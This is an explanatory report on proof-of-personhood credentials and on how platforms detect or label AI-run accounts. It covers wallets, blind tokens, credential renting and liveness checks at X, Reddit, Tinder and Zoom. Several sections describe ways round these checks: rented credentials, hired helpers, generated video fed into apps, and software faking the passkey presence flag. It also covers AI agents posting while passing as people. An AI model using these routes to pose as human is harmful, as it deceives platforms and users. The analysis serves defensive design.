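Few EU states are ready to launch their digital identity wallets. The EU's cybersecurity agency found that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. In June, *Starttermin der deutschen Eudi-Wallet 2027 in Gefahr* (2026) reported that Germany might miss even its planned start on 2 January 2027. By September, 24 of the 27 member states were going to miss the deadline, according to Euronews' *EU digital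 wallet* (2026).

*Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026) listed three of 37 jurisdictions as in production on 26 October, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. On 2 December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would be on time. Latvia now expects its own wallet in the first half of 2027, and the Commission is still working on certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). At best, a handful of countries have a working wallet, so a platform can't yet ask its European users for one.

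### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli designed the Clear Human Web to work with the first generation of wallets. It puts an issuer of blind tokens between the wallet and the websites, so only the issuer has to register and deal with wallets. By Porcelli's reading of the rules, a site that only checks tokens doesn't have to register.

Alice's browser collects tokens once per epoch, in what Porcelli calls a refill:

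1. The browser contacts the issuer, which asks Alice's wallet for her PID without any attributes and for her pseudonym at this issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the PID is genuine, current and not revoked. It records the pseudonym and the number of refills.
3. The issuer signs k tokens without seeing them, and the browser stores them.

When Alice visits a site, a program in front of the site, called the gate, tells her browser which issuers it accepts. Her browser sends back one token. The gate checks the signature and checks that nobody has used the token there before. It then opens a session in which she can read up to the site's rate limit. Neither the wallet nor the issuer takes part in the visit, and the site learns only that someone with a PID vouches for this browser. Site operators must prove the same about themselves.

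The number of tokens limits how often a person can appear as a new visitor. If N is the number of sessions that one person can open on a site in an epoch, and k_i is the quota of the i-th issuer that the site accepts, then

N ≤ k_1 + k_2 + … + k_m,

where m is the number of accepted issuers. If a site accepts one issuer with a quota of 50 and another with a quota of 30, Alice can open at most 80 sessions there. The limit also slows down automated copying. If each session lasts an hour and allows ten pages a minute, then Alice and any program working for her can fetch at most 80 × 60 × 10 = 48,000 pages from that site in the epoch.

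The token quotas can't be very small, because an honest user's browser uses each token only once and the same supply has to last for every site she visits. The browser could present one token to many sites, but those sites could then link her visits. Either way, she can't exceed the limit on any one site.

This design suits reading better than posting. If a forum asked for one token per new account, Alice could open 80 accounts. The forum couldn't ban her for the rest of the epoch, because her next token would look like anyone else's. The issuer could refuse her further refills, but it doesn't see what she does on the forum. Porcelli accepts that a site must be able to recognise and refuse visitors who comment or vote.

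### Why the bound fails with today's wallets

The bound holds only if the issuers are honest and Alice has only one pseudonym at each of them. Today's wallet design doesn't limit her to one. After using up her 50 tokens, Alice can delete her pseudonym and create another. The issuer doesn't recognize the new pseudonym, so it signs 50 more tokens. If she does this ten times at each issuer, her limit rises from 80 sessions to 880. She can keep going indefinitely, since she only has to present her PID again for each new pseudonym. She can also install more than one wallet on a phone, and each wallet generates its own pseudonyms.

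The issuer could recognise the PID instead, since the signed record looks the same at each refill. Porcelli rejects this because it relies on the linkability that the design is supposed to avoid. It would also stop working if wallets received PIDs in batches of single-use copies, which the EU is considering as a privacy measure.

The remedy is to compute the pseudonym from the PID, so that deleting the pseudonym achieves nothing. Porcelli proposes three steps. Wallets would first limit each person to one pseudonym per issuer, which would make the bound hold. They would then replace the plain PID with a zero-knowledge proof. Finally, the proof would produce a pseudonym from the PID, the site and the epoch, as in the formula for nullifiers. Sites could then check the proof directly, without a token issuer, and set k to 1. A forum could refuse a banned user until the epoch ended. Websites that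 already run the gate wouldn't have to change anything, because all the missing parts belong in the wallet. No released wallet contains such a pseudonym yet.

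## What stops a verified person from handing the account to an AI?

The cryptography doesn't stop a verified person from handing her account to an AI. When Alice signs up on a forum, her phone proves that it holds a secret belonging to somebody on the issuer's list. The issuer checked at enrolment that Alice was a real person who hadn't registered before, but that check can't show who or what will use the secret afterwards, which is what the forum needs to know.

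### Rented, stolen and lent credentials

Suppose an AI agent opens a forum account with Alice's secret. She may have rented the secret to a marketing firm, malware may have copied it from her phone, or she may have given it to her own AI assistant to post while she is at work. In all three cases the forum receives the same nullifier and a valid proof. Tokens have the same weakness, and Porcelli acknowledges that the Clear Human Web can't distinguish a rented token from one that the holder lets her own program spend.

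Someone whose secret is stolen may notice when the forum tells her she already has an account. But if she rented the secret out, neither she nor the renter has a reason to complain.

Stronger anonymity makes renting harder to investigate. If the forum had Alice's passport on file, an investigator who found the rented account could ask her who paid for it. Enrolment records could also show that the people behind a hundred suspicious accounts had all enrolled at one office on the same afternoon. Nullifiers and blind tokens hide both clues. Any method of tracing a sold token to its seller would also work on an honest user's token.

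### How operators took over accounts on Idena

The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, a blockchain project that used puzzles to verify people. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the project from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each by picking the arrangement of pictures that told a story. Bots failed these tests at the time, and even an unusually quick person could keep only two accounts verified, or very rarely three. An account that passed typically earned tokens worth $2 to $14 per round.

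By late 2020, groups of accounts were sending their rewards to a single address at the same moment, which suggested that one program held all their keys. Modified copies of Idena's app hid the key from the person taking the test. One Russian operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people who would take the tests for pay in local currency, or recruit others to do so.

In March 2021, Idena made pools visible by letting accounts join them openly, so that an operator could do the technical work without needing anyone's key. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, and found signs in every one that the operator held the members' keys anyway. For example, accounts joined or closed in quick succession and sent their earnings to the operator. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, leaving 23 separate entities. In May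 2022, these 23 controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts, and the largest three controlled about 19%. The true share may be higher, because the study left out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of the accounts.

It is less certain how many of these people understood the arrangement. Ohlhaver and colleagues call most of them puppets, who didn't know they had a key or what it was for. They infer this partly because nobody advertised a service for looking after keys and pool members hardly ever complained in public. But some members may simply have liked the pay. They estimate typical hourly wages of $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay the going rate for half an hour's work and make a profit even when an account earned only $2. Whether members understood hardly matters to a platform, because the operator controls the account either way.

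Idena may exaggerate the danger for social platforms because it paid people for having an account, which attracted some who wanted only the money. Forums don't pay people to join. But most people have no account on most platforms, so they would lose nothing by lending a credential for a forum they have never heard of. Idena also makes the problem look easier to detect than it would be on a forum. Its pools could be counted only because its blockchain publishes every payment. A forum that received only unlinkable codes would have had no such evidence that 23 operators controlled thousands of accounts.

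People have also traded World IDs, though the evidence is thinner. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite 2023 reports that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was once $30. These reports don't show how many credentials were sold.

### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

An AI agent may now be able to recruit verified people itself. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a marketplace where software can post jobs for people and pay them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 job offers that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) were posted through channels meant for programs. The share posted by AI agents could be higher or lower, because people can also use these channels and agents can post through the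 ordinary website.

The median price was $25 per worker. The study's abstract gives this as the median for abusive jobs, but it covers all the bounties except two jokes. The eight bounties for account fraud had a median of $13. One offered people in the US $15 to create a new email account and register it with a phone service. It drew 87 applications for 15 places. Five others offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to anyone who signed up with a financial platform through the poster's referral link and passed the platform's identity check.

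These are asking prices, and posters had filled under 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was never paid. Still, the applications suggest that plenty of people are willing to take these jobs. Applicants also can't tell whether a person or a program is hiring them, since the marketplace labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every poster who had used the channels meant for programs.

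A buyer can pay a verified person to post an AI's text from their own account, and that person keeps their key, phone and password. One bounty sought up to 500 people to follow a social media account for $1 each. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) audited 981 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one of them on RentAHuman, and counted the use of a personal account among the demands that the posted price doesn't reveal.

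### What 10,000 accounts would cost

Accounts without a personhood check are much cheaper. Most platforms make new users enter a code from a text message, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* describes a thriving market in these codes. An index from the same research tracks prices on more than 500 platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Min (2025) reports prices starting at 8 cents, and The Jerusalem Post puts the typical price of a throwaway phone number at under 30 cents.

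Compulsory identity checks haven't stopped people from selling accounts either. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that sells TikTok accounts in several grades, including one whose accounts have apparently passed China's mandatory real-name check.

A personhood scheme still limits a buyer, because AI can write for any number of accounts but can't enrol as another person. If an operation recruits H people and the platform allows each of them k accounts, the number of accounts N satisfies

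N ≤ k·H.

With a quota of k = 3 accounts per person, 200 recruits can supply at most 600 accounts. This bound assumes that issuers are honest and that k includes the quotas of all the issuers the platform accepts.

The table compares the cost of 10,000 accounts. Nobody has measured the price of a personhood credential, so the $25 per person is an illustrative figure taken from the marketplace's median.

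| How the operation gets 10,000 accounts | Unit price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message codes at the lowest price | $0.08 | $800 |
| Text-message codes at 30 cents | $0.30 | $3,000 |
| 10,000 people, k = 1 | $25 | $250,000 |
| 3,334 people, k = 3 | $25 | $83,350 |
| 1,000 people, k = 10 | $25 | $25,000 |

With a quota of one account per person, the accounts cost between 83 and 313 times as much as unverified ones. Replacing banned accounts may matter even more over time. If the platform bans a tenth of the accounts each month, an operation without a personhood check spends $80 to $300 a month on new ones. With the check and the quota, it spends $25,000 a month and has to find another 1,000 people each time, any of whom might expose it.

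This would hurt businesses that earn very little from each account. Tubefilter's *So, theoretically, how much does it cost to buy fake views* lists prices of $14 to $20 per thousand fake followers on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and X, or at most two cents each. A $25 account would have to follow at least 1,250 customers to pay for itself, and a platform could probably spot that activity.

The cost of renting credentials would do little to deter other operations. A government can afford $250,000 for an influence campaign, and one that runs an issuer the platform accepts could create the credentials itself. Fraudsters can pay more than $25 per credential if a single victim loses thousands; one bounty on RentAHuman offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. For a small campaign, renting 34 people's credentials, enough for all the accounts in the Zurich experiment, would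 cost $850. Someone who lets an AI run their only account as an invented character pays nothing extra.

### Keys that are risky to share

The most direct remedy is a key the holder can't give away. A phone's protected processor can stop anyone from copying the key, but the holder can still rent out the phone or let a buyer's software send requests to it over the internet.

Durak, Marco, Talayhan and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding*, try to make sharing tokens risky. Each token works only with a valuable secret of the holder's, such as the key to her savings, so a seller who hands over the token has to hand over the secret too. But she can get around this by keeping the secret and having her phone do the part of the calculation that needs it whenever the buyer wants to spend a token.

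Kretzler and Li (2025), in *No Honor Among Crooks*, close this gap with a protocol in which any buyer who can spend a token with the seller's help can also use that help to steal her secret without being detected. This makes helping a buyer as dangerous for the seller as handing over the secret.

This should deter people from selling to strangers, but it works less well if the seller trusts the buyer. It also requires everyone to have a secret worth stealing, which the people most likely to rent out a credential for a few dollars may lack. Porcelli notes that neither this design nor a related one fits his tokens without new cryptography in the wallet. The design also doesn't deter holders from running their own agents, because they have no reason to steal from themselves.

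A proof of complete knowledge shows that whoever is using a key has unrestricted access to it. A seller who had locked her key in hardware that signs only what a buyer wants couldn't produce this proof. Ohlhaver and colleagues object that it can't show whether the right person has that access. An Idena operator who had controlled a member's key from the start could have produced it.

### Penalties and short epochs

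A forum that catches Alice's rented account can ban her nullifier, so she can never open another account there. The ban won't matter to her if she lives far away, doesn't speak the forum's language and only wanted the $25 she was paid for renting out her credential.

A heavier penalty would cancel the credential everywhere, but because its uses are unlinkable, the forum can't tell the issuer whose credential it was. In Porcelli's design, the issuer can judge a holder only by her pattern of refills. He mentions a proposed type of token that reveals its owner if it is used more than a set number of times in one context. That would catch holders who exceed their quota, but not those who rent out only what the quota allows. Any severe penalty would also fall on people whose credentials were stolen.

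Short epochs make the holder prove herself repeatedly, so a buyer can't pay once and keep the credential for good. Paying 10,000 people $25 every month instead of once would raise the cost over a year from $250,000 to $3 million. Idena had epochs of one to three weeks, which helped suppress outright sales, but the operators responded by paying people to come back for every test. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that people turn to renting once selling becomes difficult, so the trade in World IDs may have been an early stage of the same problem.

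Frequent renewal also burdens honest users. If renewal took 15 minutes a month, the members of a platform with ten million people would together spend 2.5 million hours on it every month. If the nullifier changes with each epoch, shorter epochs also make bans shorter.

### Letting the seller take it back

A credential is riskier to buy if the seller can recover it. Alice could sell hers on Monday, then go back to the issuer on Tuesday, prove who she is, cancel the old key and reclaim the credential. A sensible buyer would therefore offer much less, or pay in instalments.

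Idena had a version of this rule. It locked 20% of an account's earnings as a stake, and anyone with the key could withdraw the stake, which ended the account's verified status. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could therefore take the stake and end the verified status the buyer had paid for. Ohlhaver and colleagues credit this rule and the repeated tests with discouraging sales. The rule did much less against the pools, because many members had probably never seen their keys, and the operators could close the accounts and take the stakes themselves. From December 2020, Idena displayed its web address during the tests to alert these members, but few left the pools.

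A better recovery right would therefore depend on the person's face, iris or identity document rather than a key that the buyer may control. World planned a similar option that would let people return to an Orb to have their World ID reissued, but as of December 2023, Ohlhaver and colleagues had found no sign that it was in use.

If Alice received a new secret when she recovered her credential, any bans on her would no longer apply, but if the old secret were recreated, as in SyRA, the buyer's copy would still work. A scheme could probably avoid both problems by using two keys. One would stay the same and determine her nullifiers, while the other would be stored in her current phone and change whenever she recovered the credential. A valid proof would need both keys, so recovery would lock out the buyer without lifting any bans.

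The forum could add a recovery right of its own by letting anyone who can produce an account's nullifier reset its password. Alice could then take over the account the buyer had built up, along with its followers. This would make rented accounts a poor investment for anyone who wanted to use them for years. It would do little against a week-long scam or a buyer who pays Alice enough each month to keep her loyal.

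All of these remedies depend on a conflict of interest between the holder and whoever is using her credential. They don't help when Alice runs the AI agent herself, because nobody else is involved who could betray her and she has nothing to take back. The forum would have to check that a living person is present when she posts, or give her a reason to declare the agent.

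## Can checks for a live person catch AI-run accounts?

A check for a live person can catch an unattended AI-run account because nobody is there to respond. It is much less effective when the account's operator can bring in a person for a few seconds. In 2026, X and Reddit began asking suspect accounts to complete such a check.

### What X and Reddit ask for

X introduced its "liveness check" in October 2026. X may ask for one if its systems flag an account for "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The user can send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks. Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026) reports that X will soon also accept a hand wave in front of the camera.

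Reddit announced its version of the check on 25 March 2026. Signs of automation, such as how fast an account posts, trigger the check, which Reddit promised would be rare, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. PPC Land (2026) adds that flagged accounts may include AI agents that browse the site without registering as apps, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit also removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day outright, so the check is for accounts it isn't sure about.

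Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit at first relied on Face ID and passkeys. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, praised World ID as a possible addition and called government ID services the least private option, to be used only where legally required. He also promised that no method would reveal a user's legal identity to Reddit or a username to an outside verifier, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

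In an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, Huffman says he wants to know whether a human is using Reddit at a given moment, "regardless of the tooling you're using". He isn't trying to find out who writes the posts, and Reddit has no sitewide rule against posting AI-written text, though individual communities can have one. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that the University of Zurich's accounts would therefore have passed the check. With passkeys, a single researcher could have passed it for all 34 accounts.

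### What Face ID or a passkey shows

A passkey is a private key for one website, stored on a phone or in a password manager. Suppose Reddit challenges one of Marta's accounts by sending her phone a random number. The phone scans her face and compares it with the template stored when she set up Face ID. If they match, the phone signs the number with the passkey. Reddit receives the signature and a public key to check it with, but no picture of her face, so this method is very good for privacy.

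A valid signature shows at most that someone able to unlock this device did so. That person could be Marta's husband, if he knows her passcode. The signature also doesn't show that Marta has only one account, because she can create ten passkeys on one phone and unlock it ten times. When Reddit announced the check, it acknowledged that passkeys offer "no proof of individuality".

A passkey does not even prove that a person was present. The signed data include a marker for whether the user touched or unlocked something, but the software that holds the key sets this marker. A site that accepts passkeys from any password manager therefore has to trust all of that software. An agent could run a program that imitates a password manager and sets the marker itself, with no person present. The site could insist on passkeys from attested hardware, but it would turn away people who keep theirs in ordinary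 password managers. Reddit's own summary, that "a human probably did something", is about as much as a passkey can support.

### What a selfie video shows

A selfie video gives the platform more to examine. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining liveness detection*, notes that liveness checks also exist for fingers and voices. The classic attack on a face check is to hold up an object such as a photo, a mask or a screen playing a video. A test might look for the flat edge of a cut-out or ask the user to turn their head. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers how to test for such spoofs.

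For detecting AI-run accounts, a more worrying attack is to bypass the camera and feed a generated video straight into the app, which treats it as camera footage. The video has no paper edge or screen glare to detect, and a fast enough generator can make the invented face turn on request. Attestation of the phone and the app makes this harder, unless the platform also accepts selfies from a web browser. A stricter test would stop more of these fakes, but it would probably also reject some real people with poor cameras or bad lighting.

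The main cost of a selfie is that the user hands over her face. For someone who has posted under a pseudonym for ten years, it may be the first picture of her that the platform has ever had. Where that picture goes depends on the company. X names two outside firms, Persona and Stripe, for ID verification, but that is a separate service for paying subscribers, so it doesn't settle who processes or stores the videos from liveness checks. Meta uses video selfies to confirm the identity of some Facebook and Instagram users. It turns the face into a numerical code, compares this with codes from the user's profile photos, and deletes the codes as soon as it has finished, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*

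Deleting the code protects the user, but it also means Meta can't use it to recognize the same face when it appears on another account later. X's planned hand-wave test has a similar weakness. A platform can't easily tell one stranger's hand from another's, so one person could wave for any number of accounts. Hutchinson suggests the test could be less intrusive than the other options, which is true if the camera sees only a hand.

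### Faces that Tinder keeps

Tinder, a dating app, made the opposite choice. By October 2025 it required a check called Face Check from every new user in seven countries and California, whether or not they looked suspicious. Tinder's *Face Check scan* explains what happens:

1. The user records a short video selfie. Software checks that it shows a live person and that nobody has altered it digitally.
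2. The software measures the geometry of the face, which Tinder calls a FaceMap, and computes a number from it, the FaceVector.
3. Tinder uses the FaceMap to check that the face matches the profile photos.
4. It compares the FaceVector with those of other accounts, to see whether the same face already appears on another profile.

The last two steps make hired help much less useful. A helper who passes the check on an AI agent's behalf has to put their own face on the profile, and Tinder should notice if they try it a second time. But the agent can still write all the messages afterwards.

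Tinder has to store face data to do this. It keeps the FaceMap and FaceVector for as long as the account exists and normally deletes them within 30 days after the account closes. It deletes the video promptly but keeps two still images from it for 90 days after the account closes, or for a year if Tinder banned the account. It may use these images to estimate the user's age and to train some of its safety models. In regions where Face Check is compulsory, users can't have the data deleted without giving up their accounts.

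Tinder stores these data on its servers in Amazon's cloud. FaceTec, which supplies Tinder's face-scanning software, says that customers run the software themselves and that it never receives their users' data. Match Group, Tinder's parent company, can share the data among its other dating services where the law allows, for example to find people banned from one of them. In its announcement of the US launch, *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025), Match Group stresses that the face map is encrypted and that nobody can turn it back into a face. This is less reassuring because Tinder also keeps two pictures.

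Match Group reports good results. Its announcement says users' exposure to "potential bad actors" fell by over 60% and reports of them fell by over 40%. Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) reports that interactions with bad actors fell by more than 50% in the markets that have Face Check, with little effect on revenue. The effect on Hinge, another of its apps, was smaller, at 20–30%, according to Match Group's *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March* (2026).

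It is hard to say how much of this concerns AI. The company counts spammers, scammers and automated fake profiles together as bad actors, so the total would include someone who used a stranger's photos but typed every message himself. The 60% and 40% figures also include the effect of other safety measures Tinder introduced around the same time. Match Group counts only the bad actors it recognises, and would probably miss a verified user who has AI write their messages. Face Check probably keeps out many fake profiles, but the figures don't measure how many AI-run accounts remain.

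### A badge that outlasts the check

World ID for Zoom, which became available to business customers on 18 October 2026, checks the video call itself. Torpey says it compares the face image from the user's Orb scan, a live selfie in the World app and frames from the Zoom video. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's picture. World advertises it as a defence against cases like the one at the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a call on which every other participant was a deepfake.

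This is stronger evidence than a passkey because it connects an enrolled person to the face other participants see. The Orb image stays on the user's phone, so the check doesn't need a central collection of faces like Tinder's. But a single selfie check keeps the badge on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. If someone else got into the account during that time and joined with a generated face, the badge would presumably still be there.

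A participant with a fresh badge can also read out answers that an AI has written. This matters a great deal on a discussion forum, though it wouldn't have mattered in the Arup case, where the employee needed to know whether he was talking to his colleagues.

### Tying presence to each message

If a platform checks for a live person only once, or accepts each check for a month, an AI agent can post as soon as the person leaves. One remedy is to require evidence of a person for every message.

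Gummadi and colleagues proposed Not-a-Bot, an early check for a live person, in 2009 to counter spam and similar attacks from malware-infected computers. A small trusted program, which the computer's operating system couldn't interfere with, monitored the keyboard and mouse. When an email program asked it to sign a message, it did so only if someone had used the keyboard or mouse very recently. The receiving server could then treat signed messages more favourably. Malware couldn't get signatures while nobody was using the computer, but it could get some by waiting for the owner to type, at a rate limited by the owner's activity.

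This needs no name, face or account, which makes it attractive to pseudonymous users. However, it works only if the computer's owner is not the person sending the spam. If Alice wants her AI agent to post, she only has to press a key at the right moment. The signature shows that somebody pressed a key before a message went out, but the keypress may have had nothing to do with the message.

A stricter version could compare the keystrokes with the message. A 100-word comment that took two keystrokes must have been pasted. But people also paste quotations, dictate, and accept their phone's suggestions, so the platform would have to decide which of these to allow. Alice could also retype the AI's text by hand, which would take two and a half minutes for a 100-word comment at 40 words a minute. At that length, the 1,532 comments that the r/changemyview moderators released would have taken about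 64 hours to type, which is tedious but manageable for a research team over four months. Retyping would be a serious expense for a fleet that posts a hundred times as much, unless a cheap device that plugs in as a keyboard did the typing.

More recent proposals require the person's approval. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that as AI agents take on more tasks, biometric checks should establish that a human is present and connect a deliberate approval to a specific action. On a forum, Alice's phone could show her the finished comment, require Face ID, and sign a hash of that text. Her agent then couldn't post anything she hadn't approved or change the text afterwards.

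Approval is enough for a bank transfer, because it doesn't matter who filled in the form as long as the customer agrees to the payment. But a forum whose members want to argue with people needs to know who did the thinking behind a comment, which approval doesn't show. It may not even show that Alice read the comment. If each approval takes three seconds, she can approve 50 comments a day in two and a half minutes, and someone paid by a marketing firm to approve comments can get through 1,200 an hour.

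### How many AI accounts would a selective check remove?

X and Reddit challenge only accounts that look automated, so how many AI-run accounts they catch depends on how well they select accounts to challenge and how well the check works. Neither company has published the figures needed to calculate this, so all the inputs below are illustrative.

Take a platform with N = 10 million accounts. AI runs a share p = 5% of them, or 500,000. In one round of checks, the detector flags h = 80% of the AI-run accounts and, by mistake, f = 1% of the accounts that people run. When the platform challenges an AI-run account, its owner finds a person to pass the check in a = 60% of cases. Then

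AI accounts removed = N·p·h·(1 − a) = 500,000 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 160,000

people challenged = N·(1 − p)·f = 9,500,000 × 0.01 = 95,000.

The check removes about a third of the AI-run accounts. Another 240,000 pass it, and the detector misses 100,000. If 2% of the people challenged can't or won't complete the check, 1,900 people lose access. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative case | AI accounts removed | People challenged | People who lose access |
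|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 160,000 | 95,000 | 1,900 |
| AI runs 1% of accounts, not 5% | 32,000 | 99,000 | 1,980 |
| The detector flags 30% of AI accounts, not 80% | 60,000 | 95,000 | 1,900 |
| Human help gets 10% through, not 60% | 360,000 | 95,000 | 1,900 |
| The platform checks every account | 200,000 | 9,500,000 | 190,000 |

If AI runs only 1% of the accounts, more than half of the challenges go to people, even with an equally accurate detector. A detector may realistically catch 30% of careful agents. The Zurich team's accounts, for example, delayed each reply, so posting speed would have revealed little.

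Checking everyone isn't worthwhile here. It removes only 40,000 more AI accounts than the selective check, but it challenges a hundred times as many people and shuts out almost as many people as it does AI accounts. Most of the AI accounts that remain have a person to help them, which a better detector doesn't change.

The pass rate therefore matters most, and it depends heavily on whether one helper can pass many times. If a passkey check takes 20 seconds, passing it 240,000 times takes about 1,330 hours, a month's work for eight people. If the platform instead compared faces, as Tinder does, and allowed one account per face, the same accounts would need 240,000 different helpers. That would probably lower the pass rate a lot, but only because the platform would keep a record of every user's face.

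Repeating the check every month has limited benefit. If owners who have a helper can always call on one, nearly all of the 200,000 accounts without help would be gone after three months, but the other 300,000 would pass every time. The detector would also keep challenging about 95,000 people a month. If its mistakes fell at random, about 11% of honest users would face at least one challenge in a year. The platform might still have good reason to continue, because new unattended accounts would keep arriving.

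Mistakes may not be random, though. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a bug in X's spam filter wrongly flagged a group of accounts for about 12 hours in 2026. Users banned in a wave that March complained that X rejected their appeals almost instantly. A quick liveness check is kinder than a ban to someone wrongly flagged, if passing it restores the account. PPC Land describes a woman who lost her Instagram account after a false flag. She sent in videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to.

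Reddit also plans to use comments that call an account a bot as evidence in its bot detector. Some users fear that opponents could exploit this to get people with unpopular opinions challenged repeatedly. Each challenge would be a minor nuisance if it required only a passkey, but if it required a selfie, hostile strangers could in effect force someone to choose between showing the platform their face and losing their account.

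## Can AI accounts be labelled instead of caught?

Many people who run automated accounts don't want to deceive anyone. Someone whose bot posts flood warnings wants readers to know that it is a bot, and wants to stop impostors from copying it. A line in the profile can tell readers that the account is a bot, but it can't stop impostors. Three proposals would let owners volunteer proof about their agents, so that a platform could base a label on more than the owner's word.

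### Web Bot Auth

Programs have long identified themselves to websites in a line of text called the user-agent header. Cloudflare points out that anyone can copy this line, and that agents working through a browser often send the same one as Chrome. Websites therefore also compare the visitor's network address with a list published by the bot's owner. But several companies can share one address, and addresses change.

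Web Bot Auth uses a signature instead. The current version, which Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe, works roughly like this:

1. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key on its website, say at agents.example.
2. When the agent contacts a forum, it sends the address agents.example, the time and an expiry time. It signs these together with the forum's domain name.
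3. The forum fetches the key from agents.example, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.

The forum could then label the account "Automated, signed by agents.example", and an impostor couldn't get that label without the private key. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would add a card listing the agent's identity and purpose. A platform could display the card too, but the agent's owner writes it.

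Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. An owner with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise their agents.

The protocol also suits crawlers better than accounts that post. The smallest signature it permits covers the forum's name but not the comment, so someone who intercepted a request could reuse the signature with different text until it expired. The recommended limit is 24 hours. A forum should require agents to sign a hash of the comment too, which the protocol allows. A company may also use the same keys for all its customers. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Amazon's AWS already sign requests from their platforms. Such a signature can show that a comment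 came through OpenAI's agent, but not whose instructions the agent was following.

An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a standard.

### Bots with anonymous owners

Some bot owners have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone whose bot republishes posts that a government has censored. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, by Rescorla and Barnes, uses PACT's Anchors and Moderators for such cases. An Anchor might require the owner to have registered a company or paid $100 before it issues the bot an Endorsement. The bot then redeems the Endorsement with the forum's Moderator, and a nullifier stops it from redeeming the same Endorsement with that Moderator twice in one time window.

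The forum learns which Anchor vouches for the bot, but not which bot it is. It could display "Automated, vouched for by [Anchor's name]". It could also rate-limit each bot, but the limit must be the same for every bot from the same Anchor. It can't use the credential to block a particular bot or audit its actions. Rescorla and Barnes intend this because they want to make it hard for websites to discriminate against individual bots.

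Losing the ability to block matters less on a social platform than on other websites, because a bot needs an account to post and the platform can ban that account. But the bot's owner could return with the same Endorsement in the next time window, or sooner with a second one if registering with the Anchor is cheap. The label also works only if the Anchor vouches solely for bots, because the name of an Anchor that also serves people doesn't show whether an account belongs to a bot or a person. Rescorla and Barnes describe the draft as work in progress that has not yet had much security analysis.

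### A permit from the holder

Neither method shows whether a real person is responsible for the agent. Authenticated delegation would show this by having the person sign a permit for it. Adler and colleagues suggested this use for personhood credentials in 2024. On a forum, it could work as follows:

1. Alice's agent creates a key pair and gives her phone the public key.
2. Her phone signs a permit that names this key, the forum, what the agent may do and an expiry date. For instance, the agent may post 20 comments a day until the end of the year.
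3. Her phone sends the forum the permit with her nullifier, and a zero-knowledge proof that an enrolled person issued it.
4. The agent signs each comment with its own key, and the forum checks the signature against the permit.

The forum could label the account "AI agent of a verified person" without learning Alice's name. It could allow each person one agent and, if the agent broke the rules, ban the nullifier so that Alice couldn't send another. Of the three methods, only this one limits the number of agents per person.

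The parts of a system for labelling AI accounts exist, but nobody seems to have put them together for social platforms. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find that OAuth, the common standard for letting one service act for a user on another, handles a single permit well but not a chain of them. If Alice's agent passes a task to a second agent, the second permit should allow no more than the first, but no deployed standard checks this along the whole chain. They also note that copies of one model can run in many places at once. A permit for a "named agent" can be used by whoever has its key, unless the key is locked into one machine.

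Current practice is much cruder. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If an agent uses its owner's ordinary login, the platform has no separate identity to label.

| Method | Label a platform could show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Automated, signed by a named web address | Who gives the instructions, and how many other addresses they have |
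| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Automated, vouched for by a named Anchor | Which bot it is, and who owns it |
| Authenticated delegation | AI agent of a verified person | The person's name, and whether they read what it posts |

All three work only for agents whose owners choose to declare them.

### What platforms label now

Today's labels depend mostly on what owners declare or what software detects in the content. In 2022, Twitter (now X) introduced a label that owners of automated accounts could switch on, with a link to the operator's account. In March 2026, Reddit announced a label for non-human accounts, along with its check for suspected bots.

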